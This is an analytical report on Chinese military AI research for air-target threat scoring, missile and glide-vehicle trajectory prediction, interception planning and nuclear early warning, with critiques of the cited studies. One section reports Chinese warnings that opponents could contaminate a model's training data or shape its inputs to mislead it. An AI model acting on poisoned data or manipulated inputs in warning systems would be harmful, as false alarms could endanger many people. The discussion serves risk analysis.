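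There are two common ways to set the weights. The first is to have experts compare indicators in pairs. In *Aerial Target Threat Assessment Model Based on Improved AHP-CRITIC-TOPSIS* (2025), Gu, Quan and colleagues at the Army Engineering University do this for the part of a threat that stays constant. The second is to derive the weights from the data. CRITIC, the method that Su and colleagues modify, gives more weight to an indicator that varies a lot between targets and does not repeat the others. Su and colleagues then use TOPSIS to rank targets by how close each is to a hypothetical worst threat and how far it is from a hypothetical mildest one. Data-driven weights reduce the experts' influence, but an indicator that varies a lot is not necessarily important.

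### Where the "true" scores come from

Chen and colleagues, at a civilian university in Shenyang, avoid choosing weights by training a neural network to reproduce existing scores. They trained it on 300 targets and tested it on 70. The network combines fuzzy rules with a memory of earlier inputs. Its starting values come from a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and recombines the best candidates.

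The paper prints results for ten test targets, on which the network's scores are off by 0.032 on average, against 0.048 for a simpler fuzzy network. Nine of the ten true scores lie between 0.64 and 0.71, so a program that answered 0.687 every time would also have had an average error of 0.032, slightly lower than the network's before rounding. This comparison is a little unfair to the network, because 0.687 is the best constant chosen in hindsight and the other 60 targets may be more varied. Still, the printed results are very weak evidence that the network learned to recognize dangerous targets. Its largest error was on the most dangerous of the ten, which it scored at 0.747 when the true score was 0.868.

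The true scores come from a database in a 2013 thesis by Wang Gaige, at an optics institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. *Wavelet Neural Network Using Multiple Wavelet Functions in Target Threat Assessment* (Wang, Guo and Duan, 2013) lists fifteen rows of similar data. Four of them match rows in the 2019 table, with threat scores identical to four decimal places, except that the headings differ by a factor of ten. Small aircraft B, for example, has a heading of 8 degrees in one paper and 80 degrees in the other.

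It is also unclear who decided on the scores. Wang and colleagues mention nine grades of threat, from "extremely small" to "extremely large", but do not explain how a grade becomes a figure like 0.7425. In their section on determining the target output, they write that the network takes in the indicators and outputs the threat value, which is circular if the same values are supposed to train the network. The data also look invented. Small aircraft A flies very low at more than twice the speed of sound, which no known aircraft can do. It would make more sense as a supersonic cruise missile, and the 2013 paper counts cruise missiles as small targets.

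A network trained on such scores learns to reproduce them. If a formula produced the scores, using the formula would be simpler. If an officer assigned them, the network may save time, but a test can show only that its scores match the officer's. Neither paper compares a score with what an aircraft later did.

Newer networks have the same problem. In *Research on Air Target Threat Assessment Technology Based on Deep Learning*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a convolutional network, a type best known for recognizing images, to rank air targets for electronic warfare. They built the data set from indicators they chose to describe each aircraft and its equipment. They also added shortcut connections, which carry information past some layers and usually make a deep network easier to train. Their abstract reports high accuracy and robustness in simulation but gives no figures. Because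 the team built the data set itself, high accuracy would again mean that the network's output matches the team's own idea of a threat.

Chai, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report in *Aerial Target Threat Assessment Method based on Deep Learning* that their network was more than 90 percent accurate on clean data and more than 70 percent accurate with 10 percent noise. They present the second figure as a sign of robustness, but if it is only a little over 70 percent, the network got more than a quarter of the noisy cases wrong.

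### Where it will land

Trajectory prediction is more relevant to nuclear warning, because an attack assessment has to include what the missiles will hit. The review *Trajectory Prediction Technology for High-speed High-maneuvering Targets* calls it a prerequisite for threat assessment and interception.

Predicting where an ordinary ballistic missile will land relies mostly on long-established physics, because gravity determines the path between burnout and reentry. But the calculation is sensitive to small errors. For a missile with a range of 10,000 kilometers on its most efficient path, an error of one meter per second in the speed at burnout moves the predicted impact point by about six kilometers, and an error of ten meters per second moves it by about 60. A prediction that is off by 60 kilometers can still distinguish an attack on a silo field in the western desert from one on Beijing,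 but it cannot identify which silo the missile will hit. The prediction improves as the radar collects more measurements.

Machine learning probably adds little while a missile is coasting. *Missile trajectory prediction method based on LSTM and 1DCNN* (Song and Xu, 2023) forecasts positions 120 seconds ahead for three kinds of missile. Without first sorting the missiles by type, the method was off by 2.6 kilometers for ballistic missiles, 3.9 for semi-ballistic ones, and 2.1 for those that use lift. For a missile coasting above the atmosphere, a physical calculation that started with a speed error of ten meters per second would be off by only about 1.2 kilometers after 120 seconds.

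A hypersonic glide vehicle's path is harder to predict because the vehicle uses lift to turn. At four kilometers per second, with a sideways acceleration of one g, it will be about 70 kilometers from its original course after two minutes and about 160 kilometers after three. Physics limits where it can go, but predicting its path within those limits requires guessing how it will maneuver.

The best-known Chinese work on this problem is by Zhang Junbiao and colleagues at the Air Force Early Warning Academy. According to Asia Times, they published it in the *Journal of Astronautics* in April 2022, and their program calculates a glider's most probable course in its terminal stage. The Star's *Chinese researchers say they have developed AI to predict course of hypersonic* (2022) reports that an air defense system could use such a program to start its response with three minutes' lead time. The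 South China Morning Post version of the story also mentions a "target zone" of eight kilometers, which the glider can cover in two seconds.

That zone may be the forecast error, though the wording is unclear. If it is, the result would be impressive, because the glider covers 720 kilometers in three minutes at that speed, and a forecast within eight kilometers would require predicting its maneuvers almost perfectly. The program could probably do this only if the glider followed patterns like those in its training data. The forecast would also come very late in the flight. Three minutes might be enough to prepare an interceptor but would leave a leader very little time to decide whether to retaliate.

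Methods in later papers try to identify the glider's maneuver before predicting its path. *Intelligent trajectory recognition and prediction method for hypersonic glider vehicle* defines four kinds of maneuver: a steady glide, a skipping glide, a weave from side to side and a turn. One network identifies the maneuver, and another, trained for that maneuver, extends the path. Liang, Gao and Jing also base long forecasts on maneuver analysis in *Trajectory prediction algorithm based on maneuver analysis for hypersonic glide vehicles*. This approach should work well unless a glider makes a maneuver that the method doesn't cover.

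In *Trajectory Prediction Based on Multi-model and Multi-intent Fusion for Hypersonic Gliding Targets*, Li, Guo and Tang include the glider's intent in the forecast. Their program considers whether the glider is attacking a target or avoiding a no-fly zone, and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each intent as the track develops. Suppose a glider is at first equally likely to be heading for a missile base or a city. If it makes a turn that is four times as likely on the way to the base as on the way to the city, the probability that it is heading for the base rises to 80 percent. A second such turn raises it to 94 percent.

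This is useful to a defender, but "intent" here means little more than the next destination. The program assumes that the glider belongs to an enemy and is on its way to attack something, which is part of what people have to find out in nuclear warning.

### Why a high score does not mean an attack

Song and colleagues compare indicators for air defense, air combat, naval combat, and urban and ground combat. They do not include strategic missile attack, and the methods for these four would be hard to apply to it.

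Once fighting has started, ranking targets by threat helps a commander decide which to deal with first. A warning system, however, has to be able to conclude that nothing on the screen is an attack, and a ranking always puts something at the top. If the radar tracked ten airliners, the program would still rank one of them as the greatest threat. The distance formula in the 2019 paper gives the nearest target a 1 and the farthest a 0, whether they are ten kilometers away or a thousand. With only one target, it would divide zero by zero.

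Weights based on differences between targets could also leave out the most important fact about an attack. If 200 similar missiles were approaching, the indicator "is a ballistic missile" would have the same value for all of them, so ordinary CRITIC would give it a weight of zero. That makes sense for deciding which missile to intercept first, since the indicator does not distinguish between them.

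A ranking can also be correct when the scores behind it are too inaccurate for a reliable warning. The network in the 2019 paper scored the most dangerous target 0.12 too low but still ranked it first of the ten. With an alarm threshold of 0.8, the network would have missed that target.

Intent is a much larger question in strategic warning. A real missile might be a test that went off course, an accidental launch, a limited strike or the start of a general attack. If it came from a submarine in the open ocean, even its nationality might be uncertain. The review's 42 indicators leave out the evidence that could settle this, such as a political crisis, intercepted messages or a hotline call. The review includes the number of enemy units, which matters for judging the scale of an attack, but lists it as typical only of urban and ground combat. It also includes a target's weapons, but warning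 sensors cannot detect whether a warhead is nuclear.

The training data are an even bigger obstacle. There are no real cases of nuclear missile attack, so nobody could check a network's score against an outcome. Air combat at least has realistic practice to draw on. *基于HPSO-TPFENN的目标机轨迹预测* (roughly, "Predicting a target aircraft's track with an HPSO-TPFENN network"; Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2019), from the Air Force Engineering University, uses recordings of real training flights to predict where an aircraft will go next, and reports errors of no more than 1 percent in each direction. Even so, *An air target intention data extension and recognition model based on deep learning* (Cao, Xing and colleagues, 2025) names scarce data as a problem for recognizing what air targets intend to do.

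Simulation can supply examples but not the missing knowledge about intent. *Threat Assessment Method of Aerial Targets under Confrontational Conditions* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), from the Air Force Early Warning Academy and a PLA unit in Nanchang, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Simulated attackers learn how to act against a defender, and the trained model predicts how the threat will change as the fight goes on. But the designers wrote the rewards, so they decided the attackers' aims. A similar model of nuclear war could show how an American president with a given aim might attack, but not whether the real president had that aim.

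Threat scores may still be useful near the warning chain, for example in deciding which incoming missiles to intercept first. But it would be dangerous to pass a score up to the leadership without explaining it. Like a fused verdict, a threat score of 0.95 is easy to mistake for the probability of an attack, but the nearest and fastest object could just as well receive that score when no attack is under way.

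## Software that proposes responses, and what the PLA is buying

Commanders can use threat scores to see which targets look most dangerous. The next step is software that suggests how to respond to them. PLA writers often describe this in terms of the OODA loop, a model of combat by US Air Force colonel John Boyd in which a fighter repeatedly observes, orients (works out what is happening), decides and acts. Whoever completes the loop faster can act before the opponent has finished reacting.

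### A faster loop

Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, reports that Chinese analysts expect AI to help at every step of the decision loop, which would then consist of "intelligent sensing, intelligent judgment, intelligent decision-making, and intelligent action". Yuan draws on two technical articles, one of them published in March 2026 by Li Teng and co-authors in *Command Control & Simulation*. A command system would take in more battlefield information, predict what will happen, and simulate how opposing forces might deploy and fight. The analysts expect this to produce faster and better decisions when time is short.

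In the first 2026 issue of *Military Digest*, Deng Xiaolin, Liu Mingkun and Su Junyuan discuss generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. According to Yuan, they regard it as a core technology for "proactively generating decision-support information" and for keeping up with a changing battlefield. A generative model can summarize a situation or draft a plan before an officer asks for one, whereas a classifier only labels the objects it receives. A generative model's mistakes are also harder to measure, because engineers can count how often a classifier calls a decoy a warhead, but there is no simple error rate for a summary that omits the one report contradicting the others.

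Gao and Chen, who serve in an air defense brigade in China's Eastern Theater Command, go further. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a review for the American research organization RAND (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), quotes their plan for a system that works like a dispatch service. Commanders would issue a list of targets without choosing the weapons. The software would compare what each weapon could do, assign the strikes and coordinate the fire by itself. Gao and Chen still call this a decision-support system, a term that normally means a person makes the choice, so the label is a poor guide to how much a Chinese author wants to automate.

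Wang and colleagues doubt that AI can speed up every part of the loop equally. They think it suits observing and orienting, such as finding and classifying targets. Deciding is harder because it requires a reliable model of how the world works, including what an action will cause. But they were writing about the AI of late 2025, and newer systems are considerably better at planning long tasks.

### Planning an interception

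Chinese proposals for machine recommendation go furthest in missile defense, because many targets may arrive at once and leave very little time. *防空反导智能指挥控制发展研究* (roughly, "The development of intelligent command and control for air and missile defense") lists the automatic generation of decision options among the key technologies. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *智能感知在防空反导OODA环中的应用* (roughly, "Intelligent perception in the OODA loop of air and missile defense"), apply the loop to sensing. Wang, Song and Zhai (2026), in *Development Status and Prospect of Intelligent Air Defense Operations Technology*, follow it through to fire control and damage assessment. They list reliability and practical usefulness in combat among the remaining bottlenecks, and they single out American and Israeli projects for comparison.

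*Optimizing Air Defense and Missile Defense Strategies with Explainable Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by Liu Yuheng, Yang Li and Huang Qilong of Nanjing University of Science and Technology, proposes a method for choosing a defense plan when the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of targets. If a commander can fire at each target from one of four launchers or hold fire, 10 targets allow 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, plans, and 20 targets allow about 95 trillion.

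The upper level of their program ranks the targets, and the lower level decides how to intercept them. If the lower level takes the ten targets one at a time, it compares only five options for each, or 50 in all. But the best launcher for the first target may be the only one that can reach the fifth.

Both levels learn by reinforcement learning. The network is a "dueling" one, which estimates the long-term reward Q of taking action a in situation s as:

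Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a)

V is the value of the situation, and A is how much better or worse the action is than the average one. Separating them helps the program learn from situations where the choice of action hardly matters, such as when every target is still out of range.

Delayed rewards also make training difficult. The program may have to wait a minute for the result of an interception, and by then it has made many other decisions. Liu Yuheng and colleagues therefore store past experience in several pools whose influence fades over time. They report that this makes training more stable and lets the program learn more from each example.

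The explanation module combines two existing techniques. Grad-CAM traces a decision back through the network to find the inputs that influenced it most. LIME changes the inputs slightly, measures how the decision changes, and fits a simple rule to the results. From the explanation, an officer might learn that the program put one target first because it was fast and close to an airbase. The program also uses these explanations during training.

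Such an explanation can expose a bad reason for a decision, such as an irrelevant factor, but it can't show whether the inputs were correct. If the target's speed came from a false track, the program would give an equally clear explanation for shooting at a target that didn't exist.

Liu Yuheng and colleagues report that the method beat three other kinds of reinforcement learning and three conventional planning methods, presumably in simulated battles. It intercepted more targets, used ammunition better and timed its shots at high-value targets better. Their abstract gives no figures for the size of the advantage. One of the conventional methods, mixed-integer programming, can find the best possible plan for a given model if it has enough time, but the version they tested plans only a limited period ahead, which may partly explain why it did worse.

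### Why interception can tolerate a false alarm

The reward shows how many false alarms the designers will accept. Suppose firing an interceptor subtracts one point, the interceptor has a 70 percent chance of hitting, and destroying a warhead adds ten points. If an object has only a 5 percent chance of being a warhead, firing at it scores 0.05 × 0.7 × 10 − 1, or −0.65 points on average, so the program should hold fire. If destroying a warhead adds 100 points instead, the same shot scores 2.5 points on average, so the program should fire, even though 19 of every 20 such objects are harmless.

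Stopping a nuclear warhead headed for a city would be worth using far more than 100 interceptors. If missing a real warhead is 1,000 times as bad as wasting a shot, then under the rule for setting an alarm threshold, the defender should fire whenever the chance that an object is a real warhead exceeds about 0.1 percent. The main reason to be more selective is that interceptors run out. The calculation also changes if the object might be an airliner.

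For nuclear retaliation, a false alarm is the worse error because it could start a nuclear war. A missed attack would also be terrible, but some Chinese missiles might survive it and could still be launched afterward. If launching by mistake is ten times as bad as losing the chance to launch early, leaders should be at least 91 percent sure of an attack before they launch. People will disagree about the ratio, but it is hard to find a reasonable one that would bring the threshold near 0.1 percent.

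Software that plans interceptions can also correct for a failure. If the first shot misses, the radar can detect the miss and the program can plan another shot, whereas a ballistic missile launched in retaliation cannot be called back. Engineers can also score thousands of simulated interceptions by counting the warheads that get through. To train a program for nuclear retaliation the same way, they would first have to assign a score to each possible outcome of a nuclear war. Success at planning interceptions is therefore a weak argument for letting similar software recommend a nuclear launch.

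### What leaders and units ask for

On July 30, 2026, Xi chaired a study session of the Politburo, the party's top policymaking group, on modernizing the armed forces. Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026) reports that he called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and for gradually building "an intelligent military system". This confirms that Xi supports intelligentization, but military AI was only one of many topics at the session, alongside political loyalty, corruption, training and the supervision of major projects. Neither the English report nor Xinhua's fuller Chinese account mentions nuclear weapons or early warning.

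Procurement notices show more precisely what the PLA wants. For the CSET study *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They selected these from a larger collection using keywords and a language model, which also translated them. They then read a large subset themselves and checked the Chinese originals of those on command, communications, intelligence and targeting.

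The total overstates how much AI the PLA is buying, because the researchers' definition includes data collection, virtual reality and smart manufacturing. They found no requests for major weapons systems, and many of the notices have small budgets and timelines of only three to six months. Probasco and colleagues think many are for experiments or prototypes. The table lists the kinds of request closest to missile warning.

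| Request | Examples | Relevance to missile warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strategic decision support | Predicting unrest and political tension from news, social media and business data | Could affect how leaders interpret an alarm |
| Data fusion | Combining satellite images, radar and video to track ships and ground targets | Similar methods, different targets |
| Space sensing | Calculating satellites' orbits, detecting unusual changes, predicting what satellites carry | Also tracks objects in space, but ones already in orbit |
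| Clutter removal | Helping a missile distinguish its target from the background | Related to suppressing false alarms |
| "Early warning" | Disease outbreaks, and personnel who visit risky websites | None |

None of the notices that Probasco and colleagues describe is for missile warning. This is weak evidence that the PLA isn't buying AI for that purpose, because the study covers only public notices and a contract for nuclear warning software would probably be secret. The study also leaves most satellite notices for later work. The researchers found relatively few requests for monitoring objects in space, and some of the space-targeting notices were so short that "algorithm" might have meant ordinary orbital calculations rather than AI.

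The study is hard for other researchers to check because the notices are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues withhold citations because the documents are sensitive. They also did not count notices by task, since many are vague or cover several tasks. Their finding that the PLA is looking for decision support and data fusion is convincing because they quote specific requests, but readers cannot tell what share of the notices concerns either one.

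The PLA's requests for political forecasting include one for software to predict "the future direction" of certain events and another for help with planning in response to "major international and domestic events". Nothing in the notices connects these programs to nuclear warning, but they could change how leaders interpret an alarm. If a forecasting program made war seem ten times as likely, the two conflicting sensor readings in the earlier example would imply a chance of attack of about one in 900 instead of one in 9,000. An adversary or a wave of angry posts could also influence a forecast based on social media without interfering with a satellite or radar.

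The PLA also wants such software because it doubts its own officers. It uses the phrase "five incapables" for officers who struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make operational decisions, deploy forces and handle the unexpected. Probasco and colleagues say the PLA sees decision-support systems as a way to compensate for these weaknesses. That could work for routine planning, but an officer who has trouble judging a situation alone will also have trouble noticing when the software has misjudged it.

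### What is in use, and what is nuclear

For a RAND review, Wang and colleagues looked for signs that the PLA had put such ideas into practice. They read more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 journals, along with news reports and officers' public statements. They found reports of PLA units using AI to manage warehouses and supplies, and many accounts of its use in education and simulated training. They found only conceptual discussion of using AI to speed up the OODA loop or coordinate several machines, and no evidence of a working application.

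The second part of that finding may already be out of date. The same review cites a January 2026 television report that researchers at the National University of Defense Technology had tested software that lets one person control more than 200 drones. The review also focuses on conventional combat and logistics, not nuclear command, though it covers several tasks that are part of missile warning, including target recognition, tracking and data fusion. If the PLA were using AI to assess missile attacks, it would be unlikely to say so in its journals and newspapers.

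SIPRI's February 2026 paper appears to offer more direct evidence, but its body is much more cautious than its executive summary. In the summary, Saalman lists radars, early warning platforms and two types of bomber among the systems in which China has integrated AI for decision making and situational awareness. In the body, Saalman writes that the bombers "may have some level of AI inclusion" and introduces the chapter as a survey of systems with the strongest potential for AI.

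China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, a state missile maker, began work in 2015 on recognizing targets with deep learning and combining data from several radars, according to a 2018 newspaper article titled "When missiles meet artificial intelligence". This research could be useful for missile warning, but the article is not proof that a warning radar uses it.

The "early warning platform" is even less relevant, because it warns of cyber threats. The Strategic Support Force reportedly hired a company called EverSec to supply the AI platform in November 2020. The contract is easy to misread because the force also ran China's large missile-warning radars at the time. The other contracts Saalman cites are for general software, such as a machine-learning platform for the ground forces and a program that processes text in several languages. They are reasonable evidence that the PLA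 buys AI for analysis and command, but not that it has put AI into nuclear warning.

The public evidence has changed little since September 2019, when Kania found active research on AI for command decisions but no "unambiguous evidence" that the PLA had built AI into nuclear command or would do so soon. One report said that China's nuclear submarines would get AI software to reduce their commanders' workload, but "nuclear" refers to how the submarines are powered, and many nuclear-powered submarines carry no nuclear weapons.

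Kania also describes a system that clearly concerns nuclear warning. At the Zhuhai Air Show in 2018, China Electronics Technology Group displayed a family of radar and satellite warning systems that combine information from many sources. One of them follows ballistic missiles throughout their flight "to support strategic counterattacks and anti-missile operations". The description doesn't mention AI, and it comes from a company advertising its products. But it shows that Chinese engineers have considered using one system to support both interception and retaliation, each of which would need its own threshold.

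Software for conventional command may also never reach the nuclear forces. The Rocket Force's conventional units can use a command platform that connects them with the other services, but as of 2019 Kania knew of no nuclear unit connected to it. The nuclear units had their own radio, fiber-optic and satellite communications. If the networks are still separate, the PLA could install AI throughout its conventional command network without changing how its nuclear units receive orders.

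## What Chinese strategists say for and against AI in nuclear warning

Chinese strategists have argued for years about whether nuclear powers should use AI in warning and command. They ask what could happen once leaders rely on a classifier, whereas engineers are mostly concerned with making it work. *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Su and Yuan, 2023) collects passages from this literature in Chinese with English translations. Surveys by Alex Lewis Richter (for Jamestown, June 2025) and Yuan (May 2026) cover newer texts.

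The three surveys are not fully independent. Jingdong Yuan worked on two of them, and three of the four risks in the 2026 survey's main list repeat the 2023 list almost word for word. One footnote in the 2026 survey reads only "Chinese sources here", apparently a leftover placeholder. The Chinese passages in the 2023 collection are firmer evidence.

The table lists the texts that bear most directly on warning. Several of them argue both sides.

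| Authors and date | Workplace or journal | View |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wu Xiaolong and two co-authors, 2020 | *Aerodynamic Missile Journal* | AI could identify an attack faster, but nobody can fully explain its decisions |
| Chen Xi, Ge Tengfei and Song Daoqing, June 2021 | *Journal of Intelligence* | Nuclear powers cannot avoid using AI for intelligence, but it makes false alarms harder to stop |
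| Xu Lin and two co-authors, July 2021 | *PLA Daily* | Opponents could mislead AI models |
| Researchers writing in October 2021 | National University of Defense Technology | Fast cyberattacks could add to the pressure to use nuclear weapons |
| Zhao Wei, Ye Jun and Wang Bin, 2022 | *Information Security and Communications Privacy* | Commanders need AI, but it is not ready |
| Han Hongtao, 2022 | *National Defence Technology* | AI could identify an attack faster and more reliably |
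| Long Kun and Xu Nengwu, 2022 | *Global Review* | Nuclear powers should ban AI from nuclear command and control |
| Zhang Gaosheng, April 2025 | China Institute of International Studies, a Foreign Ministry think tank | AI in nuclear command raises the risk of escalation |

### Too much data for the staff

The main argument for using AI is that it could reduce commanders' workload. Jamestown summarizes this argument from a 2021 article in the *Journal of Intelligence*. Commanders may receive more information about an enemy's actions than they can absorb, which slows their decisions. AI could screen the data, improve its quality and separate false warnings from real ones, which would give leaders more time to respond. It could also suggest responses. The article is probably the one by Chen, Ge and Song, the only piece from that journal in Su and Yuan's collection.

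Han similarly argues that machine learning could compare intelligence from many sources and help the military recognize a nuclear attack that is, or may be, under way. Han also suggests using AI to protect command networks from cyberattack and jamming, and to build networks that repair themselves. These network uses are easier to justify because the software does not have to judge whether a nuclear attack is real.

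The workload argument is strongest for routine screening. American satellites record many other hot spots for every missile, so software that reliably removed fires and reflections would give staff more time to examine the remaining signals. The argument is weaker for the few minutes after a suspected attack, when staff may have only a handful of reports and the difficulty is interpreting them. None of the passages that Su and Yuan quote gives a false-alarm rate, so it is hard to tell how accurate the quoted writers expect the software to be.

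Some PLA writers make a broader argument for speed. A *PLA Daily* article of May 18, 2021, carried by the armed forces' news site 81.cn (2021), puts the time needed to complete the OODA loop at about three days in the 1991 Gulf War, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and ten minutes in Iraq in 2003. By 2020, drones in Nagorno-Karabakh could find and strike a target almost at once. The article concludes that decisions based only on a commander's experience are now too slow.

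That series is a poor guide to nuclear warning. Finding and striking a target became much faster over those three decades, but a ballistic missile still takes about as long to cross an ocean as it did in 1991. The article is also about war in general, not missile warning.

These arguments do not describe Chinese plans. Su and Yuan note that Chinese discussion of AI in nuclear command concentrates on China's competitors. Han wrote in 2022 that the major nuclear states had not yet clearly promoted AI in their nuclear combat systems, then described what might be technically possible. Two PLA analysts who listed similar uses in 2020 were following a 2019 English-language journal article by the scholar James Johnson.

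In a section on China in the English version, Yuan writes that "the nuclear command and control systems" increasingly rely on expert systems and deep learning. The matching Chinese sentence in the 2023 collection is about the systems of the major nuclear powers (核大国) in general, so the English version is not evidence that China's own system depends on deep learning.

### Scarce data and planted data

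Opponents and supporters agree that AI has too little real data to learn from. Jamestown reports that one Chinese observer considers the shortage especially serious in the nuclear field, where a model trained on few relevant examples could give unreliable results and cause failures in sensitive systems.

Zhao, Ye and Wang write that software for judging a situation and assigning targets has little data and lacks labels showing which judgments were correct. They add that nobody has tested the models for threat assessment against real combat data, and that these models are not reliable enough for practical use. These criticisms carry more weight than they would from an opponent, because all three want the military to adopt intelligent command systems.

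The strategists propose to remedy the shortage of training data by using civilian resources and online war games to produce it in large amounts. Games could help with conventional combat, where players can learn realistic tactics and the results can be compared with exercises. For a nuclear attack, they would mostly show how people behave in a game, because the risk of losing a match by launching too early is a very weak substitute for the pressures on a real leader.

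The authors also describe two ways that deliberately false data could mislead a model. In a *PLA Daily* article of July 20, 2021, Xu Lin and colleagues warn that an opponent could show or hide information according to how a model weighs it, leading the model to the wrong conclusion. An opponent or third party could also contaminate the model's training data, introducing an error that could recur until someone discovered it.

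It is unclear who wrote the second warning. Su and Yuan cite it as page 14 of the work in their previous note, an article by Xu Jing and two co-authors, but that article runs from page 87 to page 92. Chen, Ge and Song are more likely to have written it, because page 14 falls between the pages Su and Yuan cite elsewhere from their article. If they did, the article behind the best-known Chinese argument for AI in warning also contains one of the sharpest objections to it. The passage adds that an intelligent system's warnings are often hard to verify in the real world. This makes contamination harder to notice, since a warning system may run for decades without a real attack to test it.

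Forged material could mislead people as well as software. The National University of Defense Technology researchers discuss fake videos or recordings of civilian and military leaders that reach another country's intelligence analysts. In an article on AI and strategic stability, Cai Cuihong and Dai Liting (2022) write that automated political propaganda could also send decision makers false signals and set off a conflict.

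Noude, summarizing the *New York Times* review, reports that two Chinese military institutes published an analysis in 2026 of the risks of false data amplified by AI. Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), told the newspaper that these risks weigh heavily in Beijing's calculations. Noude does not name the institutes or explain what they mean by false data, which could range from altered sensor readings to online rumors. Sun's remark is an informed outsider's opinion and does not establish what the leadership thinks.

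A forged video could convince analysts that war was near and so make a weak warning look serious, even though it cannot put a rocket plume in a satellite image or an echo on a radar. A manipulated political forecast could have the same effect on analysts.

### Errors that nobody can explain

Wu and colleagues think AI could identify nuclear attacks faster and more accurately, but they object that it is unpredictable and hard to explain. They argue that nuclear security depends on reliability and trust, and that people are unlikely to believe a system whose instructions cannot be explained.

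Chen, Ge and Song fear almost the opposite, that with intelligent warning people would find it hard to intervene effectively and stop a false alarm. They write that many countries have already partly automated nuclear warning. If Wu and colleagues are right, officers may ignore a correct warning and miss an attack, whereas Chen, Ge and Song's argument implies that a false warning may go through because nobody can stop it in time. Both could be true of the same system. Officers who have seen many false alarms in peacetime might learn to dismiss them, then give the next one too much weight during a crisis.

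The quoted Chinese texts contain surprisingly little about staff deferring to AI. The closest item in their risk lists is dependence on AI analysis that someone may have compromised, which is mainly a concern about the data. Xu Jing and colleagues warn that AI may be worse than people at telling a threat from a system anomaly, but their warning is about the software's judgment, not whether an officer would overrule it.

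This is a serious gap, because many Chinese authors answer the other objections by saying that AI should only assist and people should make the final decision. Human review helps only if the reviewer judges the evidence. Suppose an officer who examines every alarm independently would catch 90 of 100 false ones. If the same officer accepts the software's verdict without checking half the time, he or she would catch only 45, and 55 would get through instead of 10, even though a person had formally reviewed every alarm.

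The *PLA Daily* commentary mentioned earlier cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation. Those alarms support human judgment for the same reason. People on duty doubted the computers' reports. A modern officer might find it harder to doubt software that had already combined the sensor data into a single high-confidence assessment and had been right about thousands of earlier events.

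Yuan also reports the argument that AI makes a crisis less stable because neither side can accurately judge the basis of the other's AI decisions or predict what its systems will do. For example, an American commander planning a missile exercise would not know which flight path or radio activity Chinese software might treat as threatening. Human officers are hard to predict too, but the two sides have decades of experience with them.

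In April 2025, Zhang Gaosheng argued in the Chinese news site *The Paper* that integrating AI into nuclear command and communications would increase the risk of escalation through miscalculation, vulnerable systems and unintended events. In Jamestown's summary, Zhang discusses the whole command system and does not distinguish the risks of warning software from those of software that controls weapons.

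Long and Xu go further and call for nuclear powers to sign agreements prohibiting AI in nuclear command and control. Such agreements might still allow AI in much warning software. Han, for instance, treats early warning as separate from command and control. Under that division, a country could honor the ban and still use a neural network to filter the satellite detections its commanders see.

### Would China's missiles survive anyway?

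A third group of writers questions whether AI matters much to the nuclear balance. In *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* (roughly, "The effect of AI technology on the form of war and its strategic significance," 2020), Jia Zifang of China Foreign Affairs University and Wang Dong of Peking University agree that AI speeds up the decision loop in battle. They expect AI to strengthen conventional deterrence but leave nuclear stability intact, because it cannot fundamentally change the ability of major powers' nuclear weapons to survive an attack and get through defenses.

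If they are right, China has less need for very fast warning. Missing an attack would still be a disaster, but enough missiles would remain for retaliation, so leaders can wait for better evidence. Cai and Dai take a similar view of the near future, pointing to unsolved data problems in finding nuclear weapons and in early warning, and expecting retaliatory forces to survive a first strike.

Huang Zhong (2020), of Guangdong University of Foreign Studies, is more pessimistic in *智能武器* ("Intelligent weapons"). Huang expects intelligent weapons to intensify the nuclear arms race, make crises harder to control and add uncertainty to the everyday management of nuclear weapons. A country that feared losing an AI-driven conventional war might also be more willing to use tactical nuclear weapons. These risks do not depend on AI finding every Chinese launcher, so evidence that missiles can still hide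 does not fully address them.

Xu Lin and colleagues warn that drone swarms could get through air defenses and attack nuclear forces before they can retaliate. Jamestown also cites a 2022 article by Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun on this danger. The 2020 reply is that drones with conventional explosives cannot destroy hardened silos and would struggle to find launchers in mountains or submarines at sea. But a focus on missiles can miss the threat to early-warning radars, which are large, fixed and much more fragile than silos. If swarms attacked the radars, China could lose much of its warning even if most of its missiles survived.

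These optimistic judgments date from 2020 to 2022, and both AI and China's arsenal have changed greatly since then. AI has made surveillance data much easier to search, and China's silos have given an attacker fixed targets, but China also has more warheads than it had then. Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that AI's effect on stability may change as people gain knowledge and experience of the systems.

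### When faster processing gives leaders more time

Supporters say AI gives leaders more time, and critics say it compresses their decisions. In July, CISS's *Strategic Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) still left open whether AI and ever shorter decision cycles would strengthen stability or increase miscalculation. The two sides are partly talking about different things, because software can shorten either the work that comes before a decision or the decision itself.

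The time that leaders have can be written as:

time to decide = latest moment for a launch order − moment the assessment arrives

Faster processing produces an earlier assessment, but whether leaders benefit depends on what happens to the rest of the schedule. In a hypothetical attack, a missile lands 30 minutes after launch, and an order to retaliate must go out by minute 25. Radar first detects the missile at minute 10. Comparing the radar and satellite data takes staff five minutes and software one.

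| Situation | Leaders can begin deciding | Decision due | Time to decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff do the comparison | Minute 15 | Minute 25 | 10 minutes |
| Software does it | Minute 11 | Minute 25 | 14 minutes |
| Software does it, but the staff need four minutes to find out why it raised the alarm | Minute 15 | Minute 25 | 10 minutes |
| Software does it, and procedure requires a decision within ten minutes | Minute 11 | Minute 21 | 10 minutes |
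| Software does it, but the enemy's missile arrives six minutes sooner | Minute 11 | Minute 19 | 8 minutes |

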